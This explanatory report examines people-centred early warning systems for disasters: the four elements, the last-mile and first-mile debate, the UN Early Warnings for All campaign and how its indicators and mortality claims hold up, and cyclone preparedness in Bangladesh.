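# People-centred early warning systems, the last-mile problem and AI hazards

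## The four elements of early warning and the last mile

An early warning system combines people, instruments and procedures to detect a coming hazard and enable those at risk to act in time. Weather services, river authorities, famine analysts and village volunteers run these systems for hazards that arrive within seconds, such as earthquakes, or over months, such as droughts. Many of the systems forecast well but still fail because the people who should act on the warning never hear it, do not believe it or have no means of acting. "People-centred" early warning tries to correct this weakness, and the "last mile" is the usual name for the stage between forecast and action where these failures happen.

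The current definition dates from February 2017, when UN member states passed a resolution endorsing the common vocabulary for disasters in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2017). The report defines an early warning system as an integrated system of monitoring, forecasting, risk assessment, communication and preparedness that enables people, governments and businesses to "take timely action to reduce disaster risks in advance of hazardous events". Because the definition includes action, a network of river gauges that leads nobody to act is not yet a warning system.

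In the same vocabulary, a hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. The definition excludes armed conflict but includes technological hazards, for which the UN's examples include dam failures, factory explosions and chemical spills. The UN doesn't list software, but the definition is broad enough to cover an AI hazard, meaning a capability, behaviour or use of an AI system that could cause serious harm.

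A disaster requires exposure and vulnerability as well as a hazard. Exposure means that people, buildings and other assets are in a place the hazard can strike. Vulnerability means the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make them more susceptible to it. Two households on the same low-lying street are equally exposed to a flood, but one whose tenant is bedridden and has no car is more vulnerable. The UN treats disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and people's capacity to cope. An early warning system can reduce exposure and vulnerability and increase capacity, but it usually can't change the hazard.

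Lead time is the time between a warning and the arrival of the harm. In *Early Warning Systems Defined*, Kelman and Glantz give typical lead times of minutes to hours for a tornado, hours to weeks for a hurricane, and sometimes months for a drought. How much lead time is useful depends on what people need to do with it, and more is not always better. According to Kelman and Fearnley, in *The first mile of warnings means putting people first*, surveys in the United States indicate that people do not always want longer tornado warnings, because a long wait makes the tornado seem less deadly and tempts some to leave the area when they should take shelter.

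### A river flood, element by element

The UN divides an effective early warning system into four elements: risk knowledge, monitoring and forecasting, warning dissemination, and response capacity. A flood in a hypothetical town on a lowland river, where 10,000 people live on the floodplain, shows what each element does.

For this town, risk knowledge amounts to a map of which streets flood when the river reaches a given height at the bridge, and a list of who lives on those streets. The list includes a care home, a caravan site that fills up in summer, and a district where many people do not speak the national language. Hydrologists, engineers and planners do most of this work, but older residents know where the water came in last time. *Developing Early Warning Systems* (2006), a checklist for governments and community groups from the Third International Conference on Early Warning, therefore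 includes consulting residents. It also includes a yearly review of the data, because towns keep building. Forecasters use the map to identify the river heights that matter, and emergency planners use it to see which roads they cannot count on. The people who write and send warnings use the list to see whom they have to reach and in which languages.

Monitoring and forecasting use upstream rain and river levels to estimate how high the water will rise in the town, and when. National weather and river services usually do this, with staff on duty day and night. The equipment can be very simple. Kelman and Glantz mention chains strung across a river that make a noise when the water reaches them. Basher (2005), in *Global early warning systems for natural hazards*, explains that every forecast starts from an imperfect measurement of present conditions and that the errors carry through the model,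 so a warning is a matter of probability even when officials present it as certain. For example, forecasters might estimate a 70% chance that the river will pass five metres at the bridge by six in the morning.

Almost nobody in the town can use that sentence. Dissemination turns it into a message they can use, such as that water will probably enter ground floors on Mill Street before six and that residents should go now to the school on the hill, with their pets. An authority with the legal power to warn issues the message, and broadcasters, phone companies and volunteers with megaphones carry it. The Bonn checklist calls for using several channels at once in case one fails, verifying that the warning arrived, and telling people when the danger is over. Residents then have an instruction, and the emergency services all know what residents have been told to do.

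Response capacity is what must already be in place for people to follow the instruction: an unlocked shelter, buses for the care home, a plan the town has practised, and households that know the way up the hill. The town government, schools, Red Cross volunteers and residents build it. It produces both the protective action and information. A drill shows how many hours the care home needs to evacuate, and a real flood shows whom the message did not reach and where the map was wrong.

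*Early warning* (2009), from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), describes a working example of this along the Mekong. Between 2002 and 2007, the Cambodian and American Red Cross helped set up flood warning in 38 Cambodian villages. Each village had a committee that included two Red Cross volunteers and the village chief. Local people watched flood markers, sent in daily records and received simple forecasts in return. Independent evaluators in 2007 found that villages outside the programme were copying the flood markers, which is decent evidence that people found them useful. They also found that the daily work was heavier than anyone had planned for and that money to keep the system going was a problem.

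Basher argues that each of the four elements has direct links in both directions with each of the others, although people often draw them as a sequence. Suppose a drill in the invented town shows that emptying the care home takes five hours, but forecasters can promise only three hours' warning. The town can put a gauge further upstream, accept earlier but less certain warnings, or move residents to the upper floor instead. Whichever it chooses, the drill's finding about response has changed what monitoring has to deliver. The United Nations adds that a failure in one component, or poor coordination between components, could cause the whole system to fail.

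A later guide from the Red Cross federation (IFRC), *Community early warning systems*, took this further and changed the order of the elements. It recommends that communities build response capability long before they receive warnings, because it is unfair to warn people who cannot act. The guide also considers a system to have failed if nobody takes the action a warning was meant to prompt, however good the forecast was.

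### Where the model came from

On 26 December 2004 an earthquake under the Indian Ocean set off a tsunami that killed about a quarter of a million people, according to the Anticipation Hub's *Warnings as Social Processes*. Most disasters that Basher discusses involve failures of communication and preparedness, but Basher says the tsunami involved major failures in all four elements of early warning.

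Within weeks of the tsunami, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan called for a global warning system covering all hazards and all countries. Later that January, governments meeting in Kobe, Japan, adopted the Hyogo Framework for Action, a ten-year agreement on reducing disasters. It encouraged "people centred" warning systems, which give people at risk warnings they can understand and tell them how to act. The idea predated the tsunami. States had been negotiating the framework throughout 2004, and an earlier conference in Bonn had concluded that warning systems must be both technically systematic and people-centred. The tsunami brought attention and money, including $11 million for an Indian Ocean project.

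The four-part scheme came from the Platform for the Promotion of Early Warning, a small UN office in Bonn where Basher worked. Basher presented it to a Royal Society meeting in London in October 2005, in a paper published in 2006. In March 2006 the Third International Conference on Early Warning met in Bonn and produced a checklist organised around the same four elements, with a fifth list for governance covering laws, budgets, and a named agency in charge. In May 2017, three months after the General Assembly endorsed the definitions, a conference in Cancún, Mexico, updated the checklist as *Multi-hazard early warning systems*, by IN-MHEWS, an international network of warning organisations. The scheme also underlies the UN campaign, announced in March 2022, to cover everyone on Earth with early warning systems by 2027.

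### What "people-centred" added

Earlier systems were built around forecasters. Basher describes the typical one as a chain in which experts feed observations into a model and produce a warning for "users". National weather services built the best of these systems, which were an advance on earlier efforts, often started by a few scientists worried about one volcano or river. But putting scientists at the core caused problems. Attention stayed on the hazard rather than the people in its path. Separate institutions handled separate hazards and shared little. Residents had no part in the design, did not feel that the system was theirs and tended to mistrust it, and a system that the public does not care about has trouble getting funding.

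Basher used the then-recent example of Hurricane Katrina, which struck New Orleans in August 2005. Meteorologists gave accurate warnings of wind, rain and storm surge many hours ahead, but officials and the public responded inadequately. Few people understood that the city depended on levees that might fail.

People-centred early warning changes what counts as success and who designs the system. The Bonn checklist gives the aim as "to empower individuals and communities threatened by hazards to act in sufficient time", which makes protection the test of success and forecast accuracy a means to it. Basher lists practical measures for design: town meetings at which residents map their own risks, surveys of whether people understand the warnings, public representatives to oversee the work, training in social skills for technical staff, and exercises in which people practise responding.

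These two changes usually occur together, but one can occur without the other. Cuba's hurricane warning system under Fidel Castro saved thousands of lives while giving the people it moved little say. Kelman and Glantz attribute its success partly to a dictatorship that could order people to evacuate and expect them to obey. Participation is therefore not strictly necessary for a warning to work. The better argument for it is that most governments cannot command such obedience and need people to have their own reasons to leave home.

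Basher concedes that most of the time people are not interested in warning systems and are happy to leave them to the experts. Participation takes effort to arrange and to maintain between disasters. That may be part of the reason practice lagged behind the declarations. Five years after the tsunami, the Stockholm Environment Institute assessed the new warning systems in Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Thailand. The institute's *From knowledge to action* argues that national policies had still not sufficiently put the people-centred approach into effect.

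### The last mile, or the first

"Last mile" has two meanings in this literature, and writers switch between them. It can mean the final stage of delivery, between an issued warning and the people who should act on it, or it can mean a group of people. The IFRC used the second meaning in 2009 for people whom warnings and preparedness programmes tend to miss because of their age, gender, culture or wealth. More recently, the Global Disaster Preparedness Centre's *Strengthening Early Warning Systems for All*, which draws on 15 studies in 14 countries, uses "last-mile communities" for people who are geographically isolated, socially marginalised or economically vulnerable. The difference matters in practice because a better siren may solve a delivery problem, but no siren will solve the exclusion of a woman whose family does not let her attend the village meeting.

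Gaillard and Kelman (2018), in *The first mile of warning systems*, object to the term "last mile". They argue that it assumes the signal starts with experts and travels down to a public that knows nothing, so the people at risk enter the design only when everything else is finished. Yet these people already know a good deal about local hazards, they have skills and resources, and their other worries will determine what they do when the warning comes. They should therefore be the first mile, with a leading part in designing and running the system.

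Kelman and Fearnley ask how, if reaching people is the final step, the designers could know that the warning is one those people need and would use. A warning may use the word "lahar" (a volcanic mudflow) with people who have never heard it, send people to a shelter in a school where they regularly suffer harassment and assault, or tell families who cannot afford today's meal to store food for several days. Each of these warnings reaches people but is useless to them, and only talking with them much earlier could have prevented that.

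Starting from the first mile changes the order of the design work. In the invented flood town, planners would visit the care home, the caravan site and the minority-language district before choosing equipment. They would ask how long people in each place need, whom they trust and where they would be willing to go, and only then decide how much lead time the warnings should give and which channels to pay for.

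Gaillard and Kelman's own example is the San Mateo Municipal Jail in the Philippines, which holds more than 550 people in five overcrowded cells beside the Marikina River. After a hasty and dangerous evacuation during a typhoon in 2009, the wardens drew up a new plan with the inmates, government agencies, civil society groups and scientists. Wardens and guards now watch the river and arrange buses and shelter. Prisoners organise themselves into small groups made up of pairs, usually a younger and an older prisoner, and each group carries a box with a torch, biscuits and water. They rehearsed the plan repeatedly, with relatives taking part. When another typhoon came in September 2018, everyone got out before the flood badly damaged the jail.

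This is a single case, reported by two advocates of the approach. Unlike most towns, a jail also has a fixed population and a clear chain of command, and nobody in it can decide to stay behind. But prisoners are among the people least able to attend a public meeting, and if they can help design an evacuation, the claim that ordinary residents are too hard to involve looks weak.

The objection has limits, because some signals will always have to begin with experts. Nobody on a beach can detect an earthquake on the far side of an ocean. Gaillard and Kelman accept this and want neither experts nor local people to dominate. The IFRC was already calling for local ownership while still using the phrase "last mile", so much of the dispute is about wording. The rest is about power, because scientists and officials who share the design of a warning system give up some control over it. Gaillard and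 Kelman expect some of them to resist.

### A chain of probabilities

Some arithmetic shows why the end of the chain deserves so much attention. All the numbers here are invented. Of the 10,000 people at risk in the flood town, 90% receive the warning. Of those who receive it, 80% understand it. Of those who understand it, 80% believe it, and of those who believe it, 60% are able to act and do so. Each percentage is conditional on the step before: the 60% is a share of the believers, not of the town. The share of the town that acts is the product:

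0.90 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.3456, or about 35%.

No single step looks terrible, yet almost two thirds of the town's residents stay put. Suppose the town can afford one improvement. It can extend its alerts until they reach everybody, or provide buses, shelters and drills until 90% of those who believe the alerts can act on them.

| People remaining after each step (invented) | As things stand | Reach raised to 100% | Ability to act raised to 90% |
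|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the warning | 9,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Understand it | 7,200 | 8,000 | 7,200 |
| Believe it | 5,760 | 6,400 | 5,760 |
| Act | 3,456 | 3,840 | 5,184 |
| Share of the town | 35% | 38% | 52% |

Perfect reach brings 384 more people to safety, while the buses and shelters bring 1,728 more. Improving a step multiplies the final result by the new rate divided by the old one, so going from 90% to 100% multiplies it by 1.11 and going from 60% to 90% multiplies it by 1.5. The weakest step has the most room for improvement, but a real town would have to measure its rates to find that step and consider what each improvement costs.

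The calculation leaves out people who act without an official warning because a neighbour knocks or they see the water. It also assumes that the 1,000 people newly reached by the better alerts will behave like everyone else. This is doubtful, since the people warnings miss are often poor, isolated or unable to move easily. If only 30% of those who believe the warning can act, the better alerts help 192 of the 1,000 instead of 384, and the share of the town that acts rises from 35% to 36%.

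## Early Warnings for All: the UN campaign to cover everyone by 2027

On 23 March 2022, UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced that the United Nations would lead an effort to protect "every person on Earth" with early warning systems within five years. About a third of the world's people were not covered at the time, most of them in the poorest countries and in small island states. The campaign, called Early Warnings for All, mainly addresses weather, water and climate hazards. Its deadline is now the end of 2027, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2023).

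Four organisations each lead one of the four elements, which the campaign calls pillars. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) leads on risk knowledge and WMO on monitoring and forecasting. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for phone and radio networks, leads on dissemination, and the Red Cross federation (IFRC) on preparedness and response. Each works in its area of expertise, but this leaves forecasting and response to different organisations. UN Resident Coordinators, the senior UN officials in each country, are responsible for making the four pillars work together.

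A country joins by making a plan rather than signing a treaty. According to UNDRR's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025), the government lists the organisations involved in warning, brings them to a national workshop, sets up or confirms a coordinating body, identifies gaps, and then writes an implementation plan. By late 2025, 41 countries had completed the gap analysis and 17 had finished a plan. In Antigua and Barbuda, according to UNDRR's *2024 Report on the Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems* (2024), the consultations revealed scattered risk information, outdated laws and poor coordination between agencies. The country's plan assigns tasks, budgets and deadlines to local, national and international bodies.

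The UN called for $3.1 billion over five years, which its fact sheet *On Early Warnings for All* (2025) equates to 50 cents per person per year. The sum comes to about 8 cents a year for each of the world's eight billion people, so the UN is presumably counting only the people it means to help. In November 2026, Guterres said that donors had raised about $2 billion since 2022 and that about 160 countries were receiving support, according to Global Issues' *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives* (2026).

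That is about two thirds of the original figure, which now looks too small. James Kinyangi of the African Development Bank told Reuters that Africa alone needs another $5 billion to $10 billion (Jessop, Aquino and Sharma, 2026, *Disaster warning systems race to keep pace with galloping climate risks*). CREWS, a fund that helps poor countries and small islands build warning systems, says that aid budgets are shrinking and that development banks mostly offer loans, which many of these countries cannot get. WMO has money troubles too. It has cut staff, and its head, Celeste Saulo, admitted that the budget for 2027 was uncertain, according to Health Policy Watch's *WMO Calls for Countries to Ramp Up Early Warning Systems*.

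### How governments score themselves

The campaign measures its progress mainly against a target in the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, the agreement that replaced the Hyogo Framework in 2015 and runs until 2030. Target G, one of the framework's seven targets, is to substantially increase the availability of multi-hazard early warning systems and risk information, and people's access to them. A multi-hazard system can deal with several hazards, including ones that strike together or trigger one another.

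Governments enter their own scores, from 0 to 1, on an online platform called the Sendai Framework Monitor. UNDRR's *Technical guidance for monitoring and reporting on progress* sets out the method.

| Indicator | Element | What a government reports |
|---|---|---|
| G-2 | Monitoring and forecasting | For each major hazard, whether it has a staffed monitoring network, sound forecasts, usable warning messages and agreed procedures |
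| G-3 | Warning dissemination | The share of the exposed population that official warnings cover |
| G-4 | Response capacity | The share of local governments with a plan to act on warnings, and the quality of those plans |
| G-5 | Risk knowledge | Whether the country has scientific, nationally agreed risk assessments that people can get hold of |
| G-6 | None | The share of people at risk who evacuated after a warning |

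The headline indicator, G-1, is the plain average of the four elements:

G-1 = (G-2 + G-3 + G-4 + G-5) / 4

The UN calls this average "comprehensiveness". A score below 0.25 counts as limited, 0.25 to 0.5 as moderate, 0.5 to 0.75 as substantial, and above 0.75 as comprehensive.

An average lets a good score in one element make up for a bad one in another. Suppose a country has excellent forecasters (0.8) and good phone and radio coverage (0.9), but few local plans (0.3) and poor risk maps (0.2). Its average of 0.55 would rate its system as "substantial", although most of its towns would not know what to do with a warning. Multiplying the scores would fit the UN's own model better, because one failed element can make the whole system fail. The geometric mean of the same four scores is 0.46, which would put the country in the "moderate" band.

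For G-3, the dissemination indicator, a government without better data may report how many people have a radio, a television or a phone, so a country can score well without ever having sent a test message. The average excludes G-6, the only indicator that records what people did.

The number of countries with a system is an even looser measure, because it includes any country with a G-1 score above zero. When a government stops reporting, its last score stands, so the count can include systems that no longer work. The count can also be too low, because some countries have capabilities that they do not report, as UNDRR noted in 2024.

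UNDRR and WMO accept that the indicators measure whether systems exist more than whether they work. They have added 53 optional indicators to address this, but governments score these themselves too.

### The November 2026 count

UNDRR and WMO published their latest status report on 11 November 2026, during the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey. They counted 136 countries with a multi-hazard early warning system, 70% of the total and 17 more than in March 2025. EconoTimes' *UN Report Links More Comprehensive Warning Systems to Lower Disaster Mortality* (2026) puts the rise since reporting began in 2015 at 143%. Small island states had the lowest coverage, and the least developed countries, the UN's category for the world's poorest, had the weakest systems.

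Quality has improved along with the count. Average comprehensiveness rose from 0.353 to 0.559, an increase of 58%, according to figures in NewsNext's *One in five people still lack early warning systems* (2026). Europe and Central Asia scored highest at 0.630, and the Arab states lowest at 0.490. Africa's average of 0.510 is just inside the substantial band, which suggests that the band is generous.

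A draft of the report that Reuters saw included less favourable figures. Only 64 countries had capability in all four elements, about a third of the world's total and fewer than half of the 136. Only 38 had fully working cell broadcast, which sends a message to every compatible phone in an area at once, and another 17 were close to finishing it. The count of 136 appears in both the draft and the UN's news summary of the published report, but the summary omits the 64 and the 38, so these are best treated as draft figures.

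The cell broadcast gap is the cheaper one to close. According to the draft, $500 million would extend cell broadcast to every country and maintain it for three years. It would not reach everyone, because only 80% of the world's population owns a mobile phone, according to the UN fact sheet. EcoPortal's *Anticipar los desastres con alertas integrales reduce 6,1 veces las víctimas fatales* (2026) reports that experts advise keeping radio, sirens and trusted community networks running alongside phone alerts.

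Kamal Kishore, the head of UNDRR, said that the campaign was unlikely to meet its 2027 target, though Guterres still urged governments at COP31 to meet it. Kishore is almost certainly right, because about 58 countries have yet to report a system, and at 17 a year the last of them would do so in late 2029. Even then, each country would have reported only some capability, which falls short of Guterres's promise to protect every person.

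A disaster in Nepal in August 2026 shows how wide that gap can be. Jessop and colleagues describe a collapsing glacier that sent rock, ice and water down a valley, leaving thousands of people dead, injured or missing. Flood warning systems for the monsoon were in place, but the torrent swept many people away before they could send the data that would have triggered a warning. Rajendra Dawadi, a headmaster, got 900 pupils out of their school without an official alert. Phone calls from people further up the valley helped to save lives there. Under the UN's measures, Nepal would have received credit for its monsoon warning system but not for the phone calls.

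### What people hit by disasters report

The World Risk Poll avoids self-scoring by asking the public. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, pays for it, and the polling company Gallup does the interviews, normally with about 1,000 adults in each country. The 2023 round reached about 147,000 people in 142 countries, but the status report uses answers from 2025. Respondents say whether they have experienced a disaster in the past five years, and those who have also say whether they received a warning and what they did about it.

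Of the people who had been through a disaster, 80% had received at least one warning. The share was 95% in East Asia and 47% in Central and Western Africa. These figures, which Jessop and colleagues took from the draft, are probably too high, because the survey could not include people who had died, and people who receive no warning are more likely to die. The figures also depend on what people remember and what each person counts as a disaster. National figures are rough. If 300 of a country's 1,000 respondents had lived through a disaster, sampling error alone could move its result by five or six percentage points either way.

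The poll's 80% figure covers only people who had recently been in a disaster, one in five of whom recalled no warning. It does not show that 20% of the world's people have no access to any warning system, as NewsNext reports. People who have not been in a disaster may also lack cover, and those who received no warning may live in a country with an expensive system.

Among people who received a warning, 48% in low-income countries and 47% in lower-middle-income countries took protective action, compared with about three quarters in upper-middle-income countries and 71% in high-income ones. The share rises sharply between the lower-middle and upper-middle groups, then levels off. This may be because many warnings in rich countries require little action from people whose houses can withstand the storm. Published accounts also differ on whether the poll measured how many people could act or how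 many did.

The poll's figures can be used for a rough estimate of the chain of probabilities. Most countries in Central and Western Africa are in the two poorer income groups. If 47% of people there receive a warning and 48% of those act on it, about 23% of people in a disaster are warned and protect themselves. Raising reach to the East Asian level of 95% would double that to about 46%. Better alerts achieved little in the previous section's invented flood town because nine in ten people already received them, but where fewer than half do, extending the warnings matters as much as helping people respond.

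Poverty also weakens early warning systems by making it harder for volunteers to monitor hazards. Raquel Izarra, a volunteer in a poor suburb of Lima, climbs to her roof twice a day in the rainy season, reads a homemade rain gauge and sends the result to the authorities by WhatsApp. More than 60 others do the same. Izarra told Reuters that some have trouble paying the monthly phone bill, and some stop monitoring because they have to earn money.

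### Do better systems cut deaths sixfold?

The campaign's best-known figure is that disaster mortality is 6.1 times lower in countries with more comprehensive early warning systems. This is a correlation, but news reports often present it as cause and effect. For example, *Guterres* (Alsaidi, 2026), a dispatch for the Syrian news agency SANA, ran under a headline that warning systems "reduce disaster-related deaths sixfold".

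UNDRR and WMO calculate the ratio by splitting countries into two groups at a G-1 score of 0.5 and dividing one group's disaster mortality rate by the other's. The rate is the number of deaths and missing persons attributed to disasters per 100,000 people, which is indicator A-1 in PreventionWeb's *Sendai Framework Indicators*. UNDRR and WMO have repeated the calculation in successive reports.

| Year of report | Deaths and missing per 100,000, score up to 0.5 | Score above 0.5 | Ratio |
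|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.62 | 0.60 | 7.7 |
| 2024 | 3.79 | 0.63 | 6.0 |
| 2026 | 3.38 | 0.55 | 6.1 |

In December 2025 the UN fact sheet still used the old figure of eight times lower mortality, a month after UNDRR had published "nearly six". It also described the worse-off group as countries with "limited or no early warnings", although most of them have some system. The ratio therefore compares better systems with weaker ones, and doesn't show what happens when a country without any system builds one.

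The dates don't match up well either. The scores are recent, but the deaths in the 2024 report go back to 2005. If a country built a good system in 2022, the better group's figures still include its deaths from the previous seventeen years.

Income is the obvious rival explanation, because richer countries have better warning systems but also stronger houses, more hospitals and more cars for evacuation. *Implementation of the Sendai Framework and Disaster Risk-informed Sustainable Development* (2019), by UNISDR (now UNDRR), states that over 90% of deaths in internationally reported disasters occurred in low- and middle-income countries. That figure doesn't settle the question, because roughly five sixths of the world's people live in those countries. If the share were exactly 90%, their death rate would be a little under twice the rate in rich countries.

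Differences in income could produce a gap in death rates even if warnings saved nobody. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disasters kill 0.6 per 100,000 people in rich countries and 1.8 in poor ones, and that 80% of people in the better-scoring group live in rich countries, against 10% in the other group. The two groups' death rates would then be 0.84 and 1.68, a twofold gap. However the countries were sorted, the gap could never exceed threefold, because that is the full difference between rich and poor countries in the example. For income alone to produce a ratio of six, poor countries would need at least six times the death rate of rich ones. NewsNext gives averages for 2015 to 2025 of 1.8 per 100,000 in the least developed countries and 0.8 worldwide. Income therefore probably explains a good part of the ratio, but other causes would be needed to explain all of it.

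Differences between hazards could explain some of the gap in death rates between the groups. Earthquakes give almost no lead time, and their death tolls depend mostly on whether buildings stay up. In a group of countries with a billion inhabitants, one earthquake that killed 100,000 people would add about 0.5 deaths per 100,000 to the yearly rate, averaged over 19 years. That is nearly as much as the entire rate of the better-scoring group. Even for storms and floods, other defences also reduce deaths. AFP's *Climate change fuels disasters but deaths don't add up* lists storm barriers and improved building codes beside early warning as reasons why countries cope better now.

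Heat also distorts the ratio, because countries differ so much in whether they record heat deaths. AFP cites an estimate of 546,000 heat-related deaths a year between 2012 and 2021. The UN fact sheet's figure for all reported deaths and disappearances in weather, climate and water disasters is a little over 40,000 a year. If every country counted heat deaths properly, the ratio might be quite different, but it is hard to guess whether it would be higher or lower.

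Governments report both the scores and the deaths used to calculate the ratio, and errors in either can shrink the gap between the groups. A government that exaggerates its score can move a badly protected country into the better group, and a government in the weaker group that undercounts its deaths makes that group look safer. Other distortions would widen the gap, for instance if officials lower their system's score after a catastrophe.

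The UN's more careful statements present the ratio as an association, and UNDRR and WMO have acknowledged gaps in the data caused by inconsistent reporting. They also point out that the pattern has held from one edition to the next, but this is weaker support than it seems because each edition reuses most of the same countries and years. UNDRR also makes the stronger claim that early warning systems are "demonstrably saving lives".

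A better argument is that countries with scores above 0.5 also had 3.2 times fewer people *affected* by disasters, a much smaller gap than the one for deaths. We would expect this if warnings work, because a warning can get a family out of a house but can't save the house. If the better-scoring countries simply had milder hazards, the two gaps should be closer together. Good hospitals and solid buildings would also save more lives than property, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it is evidence that milder hazards aren't the whole explanation.

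The UN also relies on individual cases as evidence. After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula in July 2025, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center sent its first messages within ten minutes. Japan evacuated about 1.9 million people, and Ecuador moved more than 2,300 out of danger in the Galápagos hours before waves of about 1.3 metres arrived. This is good evidence that a warning can cross an ocean and prompt people to evacuate, but we can't tell from waves of that size how many would have died if they had stayed.

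The fact sheet's example of lives saved is Cyclone Mocha, which killed 145 people in Myanmar in 2023. The UN credits early warnings and better disaster management with saving "tens or even hundreds of thousands of lives". Cyclone Nargis killed more than 130,000 people in the same country in 2008, but some of the difference between the two tolls comes from where the storms struck. Nargis drove the sea into the low, crowded Irrawaddy delta, while Mocha came ashore much further north, in Rakhine.

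## Cyclones in Bangladesh: volunteers, shelters and falling death tolls

Bangladesh is the best-known example of successful early warning. The Bhola cyclone of November 1970 killed about 300,000 people on its coast. Cyclone Sidr, which pushed up a similar surge of seawater in November 2007, killed 3,406 by the official count. Between the two storms, the government and the Red Crescent trained tens of thousands of volunteers to carry warnings into the villages. But other things also changed, and two thirds of the people researchers interviewed after Sidr had stayed at home.

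### What people knew in 1970

Forecasters in East Pakistan (now Bangladesh) saw the Bhola cyclone coming on radar at Cox's Bazar and in excellent satellite pictures. They could not measure its strength, because no aircraft flew into cyclones over the Bay of Bengal. Frank and Husain explain in *The deadliest tropical cyclone in history* (1971) that forecasters therefore could not tell a deadly cyclone from an ordinary one. They had repeatedly warned the coast of "Great Danger", their highest level, and conditions had turned out much milder.

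Frank and Husain estimate that over 90% of people in the disaster area knew about the storm but under 1% took refuge in stronger buildings. They blame apathy caused by overwarning, and add that residents had never seen a surge like this one. There were also very few places to shelter. Alam (2026), in *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters*, counts 44 cyclone shelters in 1970 and mentions 132 two-storey council offices whose upper floors were meant for refuge. Even if these were all separate buildings and each held 2,500 people, as the largest later shelters do, they would have had room for only 440,000 people, while the cyclone affected 4.7 million.

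Nobody knows how many people died. Officials confirmed 200,000 burials and listed another 50,000 to 100,000 people as missing. Early estimates were close to a million, but many of the missing turned up when relief supplies arrived. The dead were hard to count partly because the rice harvest had drawn many workers to the islands. WMO's *World's deadliest tropical cyclone was 50 years ago* (2020) puts the toll at 300,000 to 500,000. UNDRR has called one million the official toll, which is hard to reconcile with what officials told Frank and Husain at the time.

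### From a bulletin to a megaphone

The government and the Bangladesh Red Crescent jointly run the Cyclone Preparedness Programme (CPP), which dates from 1972. The Storm Warning Center in Dhaka issues a warning bulletin with a signal number of up to 10. The CPP's head office passes the bulletin to offices in the coastal sub-districts, which have two-way radios, and from there it goes to village units.

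The volunteers then follow a timetable, which Anticipation Hub's *Simulating anticipatory actions ahead of cyclones in Bangladesh* describes in its account of a drill. At signal 4, 120 to 96 hours before the forecast landfall, they raise one flag, go round with megaphones and sirens, and advise farmers to harvest ripe crops. At signals 5 to 7, 72 to 48 hours before landfall, they raise a second flag and help vulnerable people to move. Three flags mean that everyone should go to a cyclone shelter or another safe place, as an eleven-year-old pupil explains in Gulf News' *Children take lead in cyclone early warnings in Bangladesh*. Before Cyclone Bulbul, a volunteer named Hashem Mohajon heard that signal 8 was up, went with other volunteers to two small islands and helped people there to reach the shelters, as Mohajon recounts in the UN Development Programme's *Volunteers protect the community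 from the impact of cyclone Bulbul*.

The programme had 42,675 volunteers when Sidr struck, a third of them women. Bangladesh Red Crescent Society's *Cyclone Preparedness Programme (CPP)* now lists 76,020, half of them women, with only 203 paid staff. The volunteers work in 3,801 units of twenty, each typically covering one or two villages. Many are teachers, social workers or community leaders. They receive no wages, and Humanitarian Practice Network's *Capitalising on the Cyclone Preparedness Programme (CPP) to build community resilience* describes an induction fee, an annual fee, an examination, a probation period, and requirements for age, education and financial solvency. These rules probably produce committed volunteers, but they must also keep out many of the poorest villagers. The work can be deadly, and 26 volunteers died during the cyclones of 1991 and 2007.

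Between storms, the volunteers visit households, make announcements in mosques and schools, and hold drills. UNHCR's *As cyclones loom, Bangladesh leads push to protect Rohingya refugees* describes a training session in a refugee camp. One instructor raises a red flag with a black centre, another sounds a siren and waves a second flag, and the trainees learn that all the flags plus the loudest signal mean the greatest danger. According to ISIG, an Italian institute of sociology, national officials decide the strategy, but local volunteers judge conditions during a storm and choose whom to help first.

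People then have to get to a shelter, nearly always on foot. A typical shelter is a concrete building on pillars that holds 500 to 2,500 people and often serves as a school the rest of the year. For livestock, the government built raised earth platforms called killas, each with room for 300 to 400 animals. Many killas were far from the villages and the shelters, so few people used them.

### Why the death tolls fell

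The table compares the main storms. Categories are on the Saffir-Simpson scale, which ranks cyclones from 1 to 5 by wind speed.

| Cyclone | Strength | Deaths in Bangladesh | Share who evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhola, 1970 | About 185 km/h, surge of 6 m | About 300,000 | Under 1% |
| Gorky, 1991 | Category 4 or 5 (sources differ) | About 138,000 | 30.5% |
| May 1997 | 230 km/h | 193 casualties | About a million people |
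| Sidr, 2007 | Category 4, surge of up to 6 m | 3,406 | 33% |
| Mora, 2017 | Category 1 | 6 | About 22% |

Alam notes that no Category 4 storm has made landfall in Bangladesh since Sidr, so the low death tolls of recent years come largely from weaker storms. Cyclone Amphan in 2020 is not a fair comparison, because it came ashore in the Indian state of West Bengal. No storm like that of 1970 has yet hit Bangladesh under the present network, which has nearly twice as many volunteers.

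A comparison of two storms cannot show how many lives a warning system saved, because luck alone can change a death toll enormously. In October 1960 a cyclone about as strong as Bhola hit the same coast and killed 5,149 people. Neither 1960 nor 1970 had a volunteer programme, yet Bhola killed nearly 60 times as many people in 1970. Frank and Husain attribute the difference to the tide, which was low in 1960 and high in 1970. Their own list of storms fits this explanation poorly, since it gives the 1960 storm a tide of 15 to 20 feet and Bhola one of 18 to 20.

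The volunteers had been working for nearly twenty years when Cyclone Gorky struck in 1991, and about 138,000 people still died. *Hazard Warnings and Compliance with Evacuation Orders* (Paul, 2008) reports that about 60% of people surveyed after that storm had heard a warning and 30.5% of households had evacuated. For Cyclone Sidr in 2007, the figures were 78% and 33%. Sidr's death toll was one-fortieth of Gorky's, although the share of households that evacuated had barely risen.

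These surveys could reach only survivors, so they overstate the earlier evacuation rate. More than 20,000 of the 110,000 people on the island of Kutubdia died in 1991, according to *Increasing the provision of mental health care for vulnerable, disaster-affected people*. If 30.5% of the survivors there had evacuated and everyone who died had stayed at home, the evacuation rate among all residents would have been about 25%. Even so, a rise from 25% to 33% cannot explain most of the fall in deaths.

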